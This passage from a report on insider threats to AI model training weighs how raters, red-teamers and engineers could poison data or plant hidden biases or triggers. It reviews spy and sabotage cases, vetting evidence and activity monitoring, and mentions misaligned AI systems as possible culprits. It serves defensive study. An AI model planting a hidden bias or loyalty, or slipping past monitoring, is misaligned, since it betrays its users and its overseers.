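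On this evidence, one employee could probably give a model a narrow bias toward a company or a politician. A broad loyalty that survives testing, further training and public use looks much harder for one person, though a well-funded group with better data might manage it. Vetting staff would also cover only some of the possible culprits. An executive could order staff to instill such a bias or loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists foreign hackers and misaligned AI systems alongside company employees.

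### Red-teamers

Red-teamers usually can't edit a model, but they affect it through what they report and what they learn about its weaknesses. They can do harm by missing a fault, hiding one, reporting one that doesn't exist, or leaking dangerous output.

Every tester misses some faults, and a second tester who works separately can catch some of them. Comparing their results also gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first tester finds 20 faults, the second finds 25, and 10 of these are the same. The second tester found half of the first one's faults, so she probably finds about half of all faults, which puts the total near 50. Together they have found 35, so roughly 15 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

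A tester might hide a fault in order to sell it or use it later. Nuclear plants check their laboratories with disguised samples, and a company could similarly plant known faults in a test model. That would expose a lazy tester, but not one who reports everything except the fault he wants to keep. Assigning several testers to the same work is more useful against him. If three other testers each have an even chance of finding the fault, it stays hidden only one time in eight. The company can also record every test conversation on its own systems, so a dishonest tester must either leave evidence or avoid trying the attack at work.

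False reports are the easiest to deal with, because an engineer can try to repeat the reported attack before anyone trains the model on the report. Without this check, training on a false report could make the model refuse harmless requests. Where red-teamers' choices go straight into training data, as in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, a false choice works like a rater's false label.

Leaks are different because nobody can undo them. A red-teamer may see a model before its safeguards are in place and obtain working instructions for a weapon. Adding a second tester doesn't help, since each additional person with access could also leak what they see. The company can restrict the most dangerous tests to a few people and keep the output on its own computers, but those people will still remember what they read. The case for vetting people is therefore stronger here than for the other three problems.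 The company should not use vetting to silence someone who reveals that a fault exists without publishing the dangerous output.

Vetting could also exclude some of the best testers, because they work under pseudonyms and a background investigation requires a real name. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes government background investigations for AI company and data-center staff who work with training data, training algorithms or the models. For red teams, it suggests a few respected security firms, which should also recruit the best pseudonymous "jailbreakers", who publicly compete to break models' safeguards. A company could ask these jailbreakers to identify themselves in confidence, or give them only tests in which a leak would do little harm.

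### The roles compared

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the experiments and cases so far. They apply to one person acting alone at a company that has taken no special precautions.

| Role | Reach of one person | Independent review | Ease of detection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Small on a large team; larger on a narrow topic or with a hidden trigger | Other raters' votes, if they cover the same topic | Hard for a few false labels | Good, if the company records who gave each label and can retrain |
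| Rubric writer | Every answer to one task, and perhaps similar tasks | Other workers, on some projects | Moderate; the text is readable, but a subtle slant isn't obvious | Good before training; afterward it needs retraining |
| Red-teamer | Small through reports; potentially grave through a leak | Other testers, if their work overlaps | Easy for false reports, hard for hidden faults and leaks | Good for false reports; none for leaks |
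| Employee who chooses data or rewards | The whole model | Colleagues with access to the training system | Easy for a broad change of character, hard for a narrow bias | Often good once someone finds the problem, but a hidden bias may last for months |
| Employee who edits standing instructions | Every user of the product, immediately | Code review, which failed twice at xAI by its own account | Easy if the company publishes the text | Immediate for the instruction, but not for answers that people have already acted on |
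| Author of a specification or constitution | The whole model, and often its successors | Colleagues and executives, plus the public if the company releases it | Easy to read, but people may disagree about whether a passage is harmful | Easy to rewrite; the model changes only after further training |

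## How often trusted insiders do harm, and why

One engineer could bias a model that millions of people use, but vetting engineers is worthwhile only if some of them would do so. Nobody has measured how many would. The best evidence comes from cases of spying, theft and sabotage by people in other trusted jobs, and from a few cases at AI companies.

### Five kinds of insider

Insiders can do harm without intending to. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a US government definition under which insiders can do damage "wittingly or unwittingly", and official guidance also covers carelessness and mistakes. For vetting, the important difference between insiders is when their motive arises.

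| Type | When the motive arises | What a check at hiring could find |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltrator, who takes the job in order to do harm | Before hiring | A false identity or hidden contacts, unless a capable sponsor has covered them up |
| Recruited or coerced employee | Usually after hiring, once access makes the person valuable | Debts, or relatives whom a government could threaten, but not an approach that nobody has made yet |
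| Aggrieved employee | After hiring, often in a dispute or after a dismissal | At most, feuds with earlier employers |
| Believer in a cause | Before or after hiring | Public statements, though many harmless people make similar ones |
| Careless employee | There is no motive; habits slip over time | Poor references or earlier lapses |

Ana Montes was an infiltrator. She agreed to help Cuban intelligence before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, became its senior analyst on Cuba, and went undetected until shortly before her arrest in 2001.

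Other infiltrators mainly want the salary. Since 2022 US authorities have warned companies about North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities and pass their pay to the regime. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* reports that officials put the proceeds at $250 million to $600 million a year. Such a worker might label training data well for years, but would find it hard to refuse if the regime asked for something else.

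Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, because of their jobs at the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the two gave the officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government.

Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, locked his managers out of part of the city's network in 2008 during a dispute at work. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports to WikiLeaks in 2010 because she thought the public should see them. Many cases involve more than one motive. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979. He took money but also seems to have enjoyed outwitting his colleagues.

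### What collections of cases show

Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford studied insiders at nuclear sites and in other high-security settings for *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They chose cases for the lessons each one offered, so the collection can't be used to calculate percentages. They also report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose circumstances are known.

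One of those thieves was Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian plant in Podolsk. In 1992, as inflation eroded his pay, he took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in amounts too small for the plant's accounting to detect. Insiders have also attacked nuclear sites for causes they believed in. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, planted four bombs there for the African National Congress before the reactor started up.

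The standard collection of espionage cases comes from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research center on personnel security. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covers 173 people from 1947 to 2007, and her 2017 update covers 209 up to 2015. Money was a leading motive during the Cold War. Among those who began spying after 1990, divided loyalties mattered more, and about four in five received no payment. About two thirds of this later group volunteered, approaching a foreign service themselves, so looking for people whom a foreign service has already approached would miss many spies.

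Carnegie Mellon University keeps a much larger collection, which had passed 700 cases by 2012 and covers sabotage, fraud and theft of company secrets. Its researchers and the US Secret Service examined 49 attacks between 1996 and 2002 in *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005). Revenge was at least part of the motive for 84% of the attackers. A particular event at work, such as a dismissal or a quarrel with a manager, set off 92% of the attacks. More than half of the attackers had already left the organization, so closing their accounts properly might have stopped some of them.

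A criminal-record check may not help much to identify saboteurs. About 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, and Robert Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that police arrest roughly the same share of all Americans by the age of 23.

A later Carnegie Mellon study by Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) examined 80 cases of fraud in financial firms, 67 of them committed by insiders. On average, more than five years passed between an insider's hiring and the start of the fraud, and another 32 months before anyone detected it. By contrast, employees who steal company secrets often take the files within a month of resigning, when they already have another job in view.

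These delays matter for AI companies because their staff and raters stay for very different lengths of time. An engineer who stays for five years has time to fall into debt, quarrel with a manager or lose faith in the company, so a check at hiring would miss much of the risk. A rater on a project as short as Katya's has little time to develop a grievance, although being dropped without warning can easily cause one. Among raters, infiltrators and careless workers probably account for a larger share of the risk.

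### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. He was one of the country's leading anthrax vaccine researchers and had helped the FBI analyze the spores.

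Ivins had a long record of disturbing behavior. He had been obsessed since college with a sorority, Kappa Kappa Gamma, and had broken into its buildings. He had stolen a member's laboratory notebook and vandalized her home. On a medical form in 1987, he reported symptoms that should have prompted questions. In 2000 he told a counselor that he had planned to poison a young woman. He also described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague.

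A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, led by Gregory Saathoff, reviewed Ivins's sealed medical records after his death and published its findings in 2011. The panel believed the records should have disqualified him from working with anthrax. Ivins had consented to their release, so the Army could have obtained much of this information, but nobody followed up. Some of his worst conduct came before the Army hired him, though it hadn't led to a conviction that an ordinary record check would find.

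The FBI's case against Ivins rested partly on the spores in the letters, which shared rare genetic variants with those in a flask he had prepared and kept. He had also spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before each mailing. Investigators thought his motive was to revive the troubled vaccine program to which he had given his career. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury heard the evidence.

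The National Research Council, which reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request, concluded in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but didn't prove it. More than a hundred other people had access to those spores. The FBI had also earlier spent years wrongly pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

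The Saathoff panel found the case against Ivins persuasive, but the FBI had already named him when the panel examined his life, and a troubled life looks more sinister when the person is a suspect. If the FBI was right, a murderer held a trusted post for two decades while his files contained signs of danger. Otherwise, nobody noticed warning signs in the actual murderer, and the signs in Ivins's files made an innocent man look guilty. Either way, officials had good reason to take Ivins off anthrax work before 2001. The attacks also changed how American laboratories vet people who handle dangerous pathogens.

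### Theft and spying at AI companies

The clearest case at an AI company is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he joined in May 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. He was also setting up his own AI company in China, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

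In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

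Ding seems to have been an ordinary employee who saw an opportunity. A check in 2019 would have come before the theft and, apparently, before a Chinese start-up offered him a job.

The case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On September 30, 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believes someone installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025. They allege that cameras recorded him near the room, which he had no authority to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

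Constantin (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or trade-secret theft, though they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. OpenAI has found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

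On November 24 a magistrate judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors say their investigation is unfinished. They also say his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may involve trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Jury selection begins on January 20, 2027. If the prosecutors' dates are right, some of the recording went unnoticed for weeks before staff found the device.

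Anthropic said in its 2026 securities filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). It also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies write such risk disclosures broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the quoted passage doesn't give the number of applicants. But it does show that Anthropic faces infiltration attempts that an identity check at hiring could stop.

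All these cases concern theft of secrets, and none of the people involved is accused of changing how a model behaves, as someone did to Grok in May 2025. Theft is probably more common because it pays better. Ding's files could help him start a company or get a senior job, whereas a slanted model benefits an employee only if he cares about the cause or somebody is paying him. A slanted model is also harder to notice than a large upload, so theft may seem more common partly because companies detect it more often.

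### A rough rate per 10,000 people

The rate of insider harm is the number of cases divided by the total years worked by everyone who was in a position to cause such harm (person-years). The table shows three attempts to estimate it.

| Group | Known cases | Approximate person-years | Cases per 10,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with security clearances, 1947–2015 | 209 spies | 200 million | 0.01 |
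| Certified US military nuclear staff, 1975–1990 | No stolen warhead | 1.5 million | Probably below 0.02 |
| AI company staff with access to models or research, 2022–2026 | 1 conviction, or 4 cases including disputed ones | 75,000 | 0.13 to 0.53 |

The figure in the espionage row is based on an average of three million cleared people. It slightly overstates the known rate, because some of the spies Herbig counted had no clearance.

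The nuclear row uses enrollment figures compiled by Abrams, which average about 93,000 people over 16 years. When a study finds no cases in N person-years, statisticians often take 3/N as an upper limit, since a higher true rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Here that gives 0.02 per 10,000 person-years. But this limit applies only to successful theft by screened people who also had to get past guards, locks and a partner, and many more may have been willing to steal.

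For AI companies, the denominator is a guess of 15,000 people on average over five years. The four cases are Ding, the ByteDance intern, the May edit to Grok and the recorder at OpenAI. Only Ding's has led to a conviction, and the count leaves out civil lawsuits over files that departing engineers allegedly took. With so few cases, chance matters a good deal, and a true rate anywhere between about 0.15 and 1.4 per 10,000 people per year could have produced four.

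The known cases are also a biased sample. Clumsy thieves are easier to catch, and the judge's description of Ding suggests that he was clumsy. Cases that reach court are more likely to involve a foreign government or a famous company. Studying a group because something terrible happened there exaggerates the rate even more. Abrams wrote about the Bangor submarine base because two certified technicians there committed murder within seven months. The certified workforce was 1,024, so the rate was roughly 20 murderers per 10,000 people in under a year.

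However, counts of known cases miss insiders who have not yet been caught. Montes spied for 16 years before her arrest, and Hanssen started 22 years before his, though with long pauses. If cases at AI companies took as long to surface as the bank frauds, a five-year count would include only those that began in the first 28 months, or a little under half.

Companies may also fail to look for insider harm. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), OpenAI employees had warned for years that lax controls could let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information. A company that catches someone can dismiss them quietly to avoid publicity. Sometimes investigators know that sabotage occurred but not who did it. In 2014 somebody drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear plant, shutting it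 down for months, and years of investigation failed to identify the culprit.

If delay hid half of the cases and companies disclosed only one in five of those they found, the true number would be ten times the known one, and the rate for AI companies would be about 5 per 10,000 a year instead of 0.53. Allowing for luck as well, a cautious range for serious deliberate harm of any kind is 0.1 to 10 per 10,000 trusted people a year. The low end takes Ding's conviction at face value and assumes that almost nothing is hidden. A working figure of 1 is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but this is a judgment and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

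At a company where 1,000 people can reach the models or the research, a rate of 1 per 10,000 people per year means one serious case a decade. A rate of 10 would mean one a year, and a rate of 0.1 would mean one a century. Deliberate damage to a model's values should be rarer still, since only one of the four cases, the Grok edit, changed what a model told its users.

### Why there is no rate for raters

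Nobody can make even this rough estimate for raters. A supplier that notices bad labels can simply stop offering the rater work, and usually has no reason to find out whether the rater was malicious, tired or using a chatbot. Sabotage also looks much like honest disagreement, so a rater who slanted a few hundred comparisons might never appear in any record. The spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' datasets don't show how common sabotage is, because they wanted easy money and there is no sign that they meant to change a model.

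The people who could do harm are also hard to count. Raters join for a few days, leave, and return on another project. One person may use several accounts or lend an account to a friend.

Even a reliable annual rate of harm by employees could not be used to estimate infiltration, because infiltrators already have their motive when they are hired, so their number depends on how many people are hired. Suppose a supplier has 30,000 workers at any time and each stays for three months. It would then hire 120,000 people a year. If one new hire in 10,000 were an infiltrator, there would be 12 infiltrators a year. If harm instead arose at a rate of one case a year for every 10,000 workers, as it might among employees with grievances, there would be three cases a year.

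## Whether screening can tell who will do harm

If one trusted employee in 10,000 does serious harm in a year, a screen has to pick that person out of the 10,000 or frighten them away. Sabotage is too rare to study, so almost all the evidence on whether screening can do this concerns theft, absenteeism, arrests and lies about staged crimes.

### What it means for a test to work

Suppose a company tests 1,000 applicants and hires all of them, whatever their results. Over the next year, 100 of them commit ordinary misconduct, such as stealing or faking timesheets.

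| | Commits misconduct | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Test clears the person | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test's sensitivity is the share of wrongdoers it flags, here 60%. Its specificity is the share of harmless people it clears, here 80% (720 out of 900). A company can raise sensitivity by flagging people on weaker grounds, but this lowers specificity.

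Predictive validity is how closely test results match later conduct. Psychologists usually express it as a correlation, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. In this table it is 0.28. If the company flagged 240 people at random, it would catch about 24 of the 100 wrongdoers, and a test with correlation r would catch roughly 128 × r more. With a correlation of 0.15 it would catch about 43, and with 0.40 about 75. The conversion is rough because most studies compare scores with the amount of misconduct rather than with whether any occurred.

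Nobody could fill in such a table for sabotage. Even a sample of 40 saboteurs would give a test's sensitivity only to within about 15 percentage points either way. If there were one case per 10,000 people each year, finding 40 would take 400,000 person-years, or 400 years at a company with 1,000 trusted staff. The company would also have to hire people who failed the test to see what they did. Any figure for how many saboteurs a screen catches is therefore a guess, including the 50% used earlier to illustrate the value of screening engineers.

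A test that predicts ordinary misconduct might also predict harm by a careless engineer, whose lapses resemble that misconduct, but it probably doesn't predict sabotage by an infiltrator, who has every reason to arrive on time and follow the rules.

### Criminal and credit records

A criminal-record check matches an applicant's details against court and police files, but it can miss some records. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* cites a study in which private checking services overlooked a significant number of them.

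A criminal record also predicts less than many employers assume. Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader followed 1.3 million people who enlisted in the US military between 2002 and 2009. Legal offenses later led to the discharge of 6.6% of those with felony records and 5% of those without, according to UMass Amherst, Lundquist's university. Recruits with felony records were also 32% more likely than similar recruits to reach the rank of sergeant. However, the military had admitted them only after a "whole person" review, so they were probably more reliable than most people with a felony record.

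In American call centers, sales staff with criminal records were about a third more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs for misconduct. In customer service, the difference was smaller and may have been due to chance. In both jobs, people with records were less likely to quit.

Some high-security employers use a fixed list of disqualifying convictions. Denver (2021), in *Shifting Peaks and Cumulative Consequences*, examined the list for aviation jobs and found that only half of the listed offenses were followed by consistently higher rates of later arrest than unlisted offenses. Because convictions peak at age 20 and disqualification lasts for years, its effects peak at age 28, when many of these people may have stopped offending.

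Employers check credit reports partly because unpaid debts may indicate irresponsibility, and partly because people who need money are easier to bribe. The research tests only the first idea. *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) found that employees with better scores performed their tasks better, but that scores did not predict deviant behavior at work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring* reports that Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer found no link between credit history and misconduct among 178 employees of a financial company. A sample that small would often miss a correlation of 0.15, so a weak link remains possible. As for bribery, about four in five of the Americans who began spying after 1990 received no payment, so debt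 is a poor guide to recent spies at least.

### Integrity tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers have used for decades, mostly to reduce theft. Overt tests contain direct questions about what applicants think of stealing from an employer, and sometimes about whether they have done it. Personality-based tests use less obvious questions to score traits such as dependability.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) combined 665 correlations from studies of these tests. A journal published the results in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. The average correlation with misconduct was 0.47, but many of the studies could not show that the tests predict it. Some relied on people to admit their own misconduct, and a person frank enough to admit it on one questionnaire will probably admit it on another. Many tested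 existing employees and measured their conduct at the same time.

The most relevant studies tested applicants, waited, and then counted misconduct that someone other than the applicant had recorded. In those studies, the correlation between test scores and misconduct was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was 0.13. By the conversion above, a test with that correlation would catch about 41 thieves in 100, compared with 24 by chance.

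Twenty years later, in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues repeated the analysis with 104 studies that met professional standards for validating tests. The overall correlation between test scores and misconduct was 0.32. It was 0.42 when misconduct was measured by people's own reports, but only 0.15 when measured by employers' records and 0.11 when measured by other people's reports. The results also seemed to depend on who did the research. For job performance, the correlation averaged 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

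The two teams then argued about the gap. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), Ones and her coauthors objected that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their criteria. Some types of study they excluded gave suspiciously high figures, such as 0.80 for studies that compared integrity tests with polygraph results.

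Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to settle the dispute by comparing only studies that tested applicants and used later, independent records of their conduct. They concluded that neither the choice of studies nor the statistical corrections was likely to explain the difference. No one could identify the cause because neither team had documented its data fully enough.

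More recently, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the correlation between integrity tests and job performance at 0.31, down from the 0.41 that Ones and colleagues had reported. They lowered the estimates for many kinds of test, in some cases because of newer data and in others because they judged an earlier statistical correction to be flawed. When a company hires only high scorers, their scores fall in a narrow range, so the correlation among them understates how well the test predicts performance across all applicants. Researchers had long corrected for this by raising the figure. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees, whom the company had usually chosen on other grounds, so the correlation needed little correction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind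 Their Recommendation*, dispute this reasoning.

Results also vary widely around the average from one workplace to another. On Sackett and colleagues' figures, the correlation with performance would be below 0.05 in about one workplace in ten, so a company that bought an integrity test for its raters could not assume it would get the average result.

Ones and colleagues answer the objection that dishonesty is too rare for testing to be worthwhile. They argue that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject people anyway, and that even a modestly valid test will lead to fewer mistakes than choosing without one. This is a good argument for using a test to rank applicants, but it does not justify removing people who already have the job, because the employer does not have to remove anyone.

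They also suspect that the tests all measure much the same thing, general conscientiousness. If so, an integrity test might help a supplier avoid raters who click at random or paste their tasks into a chatbot, but not a disciplined foreign agent.

### Clinical and personality assessment

The standardized test psychologists give in nuclear programs is typically a long questionnaire, such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. It compares a person's pattern of true-or-false answers with the patterns of people who have known disorders, and includes items meant to detect anyone trying to look more virtuous than they are.

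Clinicians can often recognize psychosis, severe depression or alcohol dependence, any of which might make someone unfit to handle a warhead now. Predicting what a person will do in three years is much harder, even in groups where harm is common. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of tools for predicting violence and other crime, covering almost 25,000 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. About a quarter went on to offend. Of the people the violence tools rated as risky, 41% later committed a violent offense, compared with 9% of those rated low-risk. The other 59% of the risky group were false alarms, and that share would probably be higher among engineers at an AI company, who are far less violent to begin with.

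Interviews may add less than they seem to. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared clinicians' predictions with simple formulas across 136 studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. *Lie Detection*, a review in a psychology journal, reports that people can barely detect lies from someone's manner, though they do better when they systematically analyze what the person says.

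Ordinary personality traits predict job performance only weakly. Sackett and colleagues report correlations of 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.09 for emotional stability. These rise to 0.25 and 0.23 when the questions are specifically about behavior at work.

The strongest case for clinical assessment is probably that of Bruce Ivins, whose medical form warranted follow-up questions rather than a new test.

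### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Lying can change all of these, but so can fear, anger or deliberate effort. The standard assessment remains the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the evidence on polygraphs for the Department of Energy's laboratories.

The National Research Council found that polygraph tests had a median accuracy of 0.86 in controlled studies. This means that if one liar and one truthful person take the test, the liar's chart looks more deceptive 86% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. But most of those studies tested volunteers on a single known event, such as a staged theft, and the volunteers had little to lose. The council thought the studies overstated the test's accuracy in practice.

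A screening examiner has a harder task, because there is no particular event to ask about. Two people who have both taken an office document home by mistake may react differently to a general question about mishandling secrets, and both may be unsure what a truthful answer would be. When screening job applicants, the examiner must also use past conduct of one kind, such as drug use, to predict future conduct of another, such as leaking secrets. The council found neither a plausible theory nor evidence to justify this inference.

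Spies can also prepare for a polygraph test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying, and Ana Montes, another spy, passed one in 1994. Two cases don't establish a failure rate, but they show that the test can miss the people it is meant to catch. The council concluded that a polygraph program strict enough to catch most serious offenders would wrongly implicate hundreds or more innocent employees for each offender it caught. It also found essentially no evidence that the polygraph adds anything to what other methods reveal.

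Defenders of the polygraph have since claimed accuracy of 90% or better. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) concluded that the quality of the newer research had hardly improved and that the 2003 findings still stood. The Department of Energy began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening of employees in October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

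### What colleagues and databases reveal

People who work with an attacker every day often notice something before the attack. In the 49 cases of computer sabotage that Keeney and colleagues studied, about four in five attackers had already worried supervisors or coworkers by their behavior. In nearly a third of cases, somebody else knew something about the plan. These figures suggest high sensitivity, but they can't be used to estimate specificity, because the researchers studied only attackers and did not count the angry, late or quarrelsome employees who never attacked anything.

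People who notice warning signs also don't always report them. In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. Air Force investigators found that members of his unit had seen him take notes on classified intelligence and look up material unrelated to his job. Some of his superiors deliberately held back details because they feared that security officials would overreact. Colleagues of the suicidal Marine at Bangor had also kept quiet.

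In continuous record checks, software compares a list of cleared employees with criminal, financial and other databases, and alerts an official when something new appears. These checks don't depend on anyone's willingness to report a friend. Officials used to reinvestigate people only every five or ten years. Aaron Alexis received a security clearance in 2008. Police arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun through his apartment ceiling, and in August 2013 he told officers that he was hearing voices. Within six weeks he killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard, where he worked as a contractor. An automated check would probably have found the arrest, but it might have missed his report of hearing voices.

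The US government has since made continuous checks a central part of its clearance system. These checks find arrests and bankruptcies sooner, but only if the event has reached a database, and an employee who quietly comes to hate his employer creates no such record. The Defense Department had enrolled all of its cleared staff by October 2021, and Teixeira began posting secrets a few months later.

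### Software that flags unusual activity

Pistillo and colleagues note that US policy requires monitoring user activity on all classified networks. The usual method is to learn what each person normally opens, copies and sends, and when, then alert an analyst to large departures from that pattern. Newer systems use language models to read messages, or map who communicates with whom.

Developers have very few real saboteurs on whom to test detection systems, so they use invented ones. Carnegie Mellon researchers created a widely used set of artificial records for this purpose. In one version, 70 of the 1,000 imaginary employees are malicious, which is 700 times the assumed rate of one in 10,000. The malicious employees also behave as the programmers expected such people to behave.

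In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a review from a Department of Energy laboratory, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) warn that success on such substitutes may not carry over to real workplaces. They see promise in AI that monitors systems around the clock and finds patterns scattered across several of them. But they argue that nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because such cases are very rare, there is little data on them, and a false accusation does severe harm.

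They would limit AI to giving information to a human evaluator. If a system flags a forged diploma or an undisclosed arrest, someone can check the claim. No one can check a score for a person's overall trustworthiness in the same way, because there is no agreed correct score to compare it with. An AI company choosing between such products would do better to buy one that flags specific facts.

Monitoring can also fail against a thief who knows what it detects. According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google did not catch him for more than a year.

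Software that tracks unusual activity would be even less useful against a dishonest rater, because a false label takes the same click as an honest one. The software could reveal that someone rated 200 answers in ten minutes or kept switching to a chatbot, so it is a reasonable tool against carelessness and fraud. An engineer's edits to a grader's instructions would also look routine, unless he made them at a strange hour or in a project that isn't his.

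### The case for screening despite weak prediction

A defender of screening can accept almost all of this and still have a case, because a screen can prevent harm without predicting it. People with something to hide may not apply. If a share d of would-be saboteurs stays away, and the screen catches a share s of the rest, the total share it stops is

d + (1 − d) × s

If s is only 10%, screening stops one saboteur in ten. If the prospect of screening also deters 20% of saboteurs, the total stopped or deterred rises to 28%. In the earlier example of one saboteur in 10,000 engineers and $100 million of damage, this raises the value of screening each engineer from $1,000 to $2,800.

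Nobody knows the real value of d. The National Research Council accepted that a test can deter people who believe in it, and lead them to confess, whether or not it is valid. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. It also feared that officials would trust the test too and relax other precautions.

The best evidence that testing deters people comes from military drug testing. In the Defense Department's anonymous surveys, the share of service members who had used illegal drugs in the past month fell from about 28% in 1980 to 5% in 1988, after the armed forces expanded random testing. Drug use was also falling among civilians, so testing doesn't explain the whole decline. A would-be saboteur also has much less to fear from a questionnaire than a drug user has from repeated, random tests for a physical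 substance.

Identity checks have firmer support than deterrence, because there is a correct answer to whether an applicant is who he claims to be. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains people in computer security, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. The company's security software caught him when he started loading malware onto his work laptop. The background check failed because the stolen identity belonged to a real person with a clean record, so a useful check has to establish that the record is the applicant's own. Such a check would not have stopped Montes, who spied under her own name.

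Screening may also lead to help before a crisis. The most encouraging evidence comes from the US Air Force, which began a suicide-prevention program in the mid-1990s. Kerry Knox and colleagues reported in 2003 that the suicide rate was a third lower after the program began, and that homicides had fallen by about half. They compared the years before and after without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. The program worked mainly by training people to spot distress and by making it safer to ask for help. A company could do both without certifying anyone. Screening could discourage an engineer from seeking help if they expect to lose access for admitting to depression.

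### A contractor in another country

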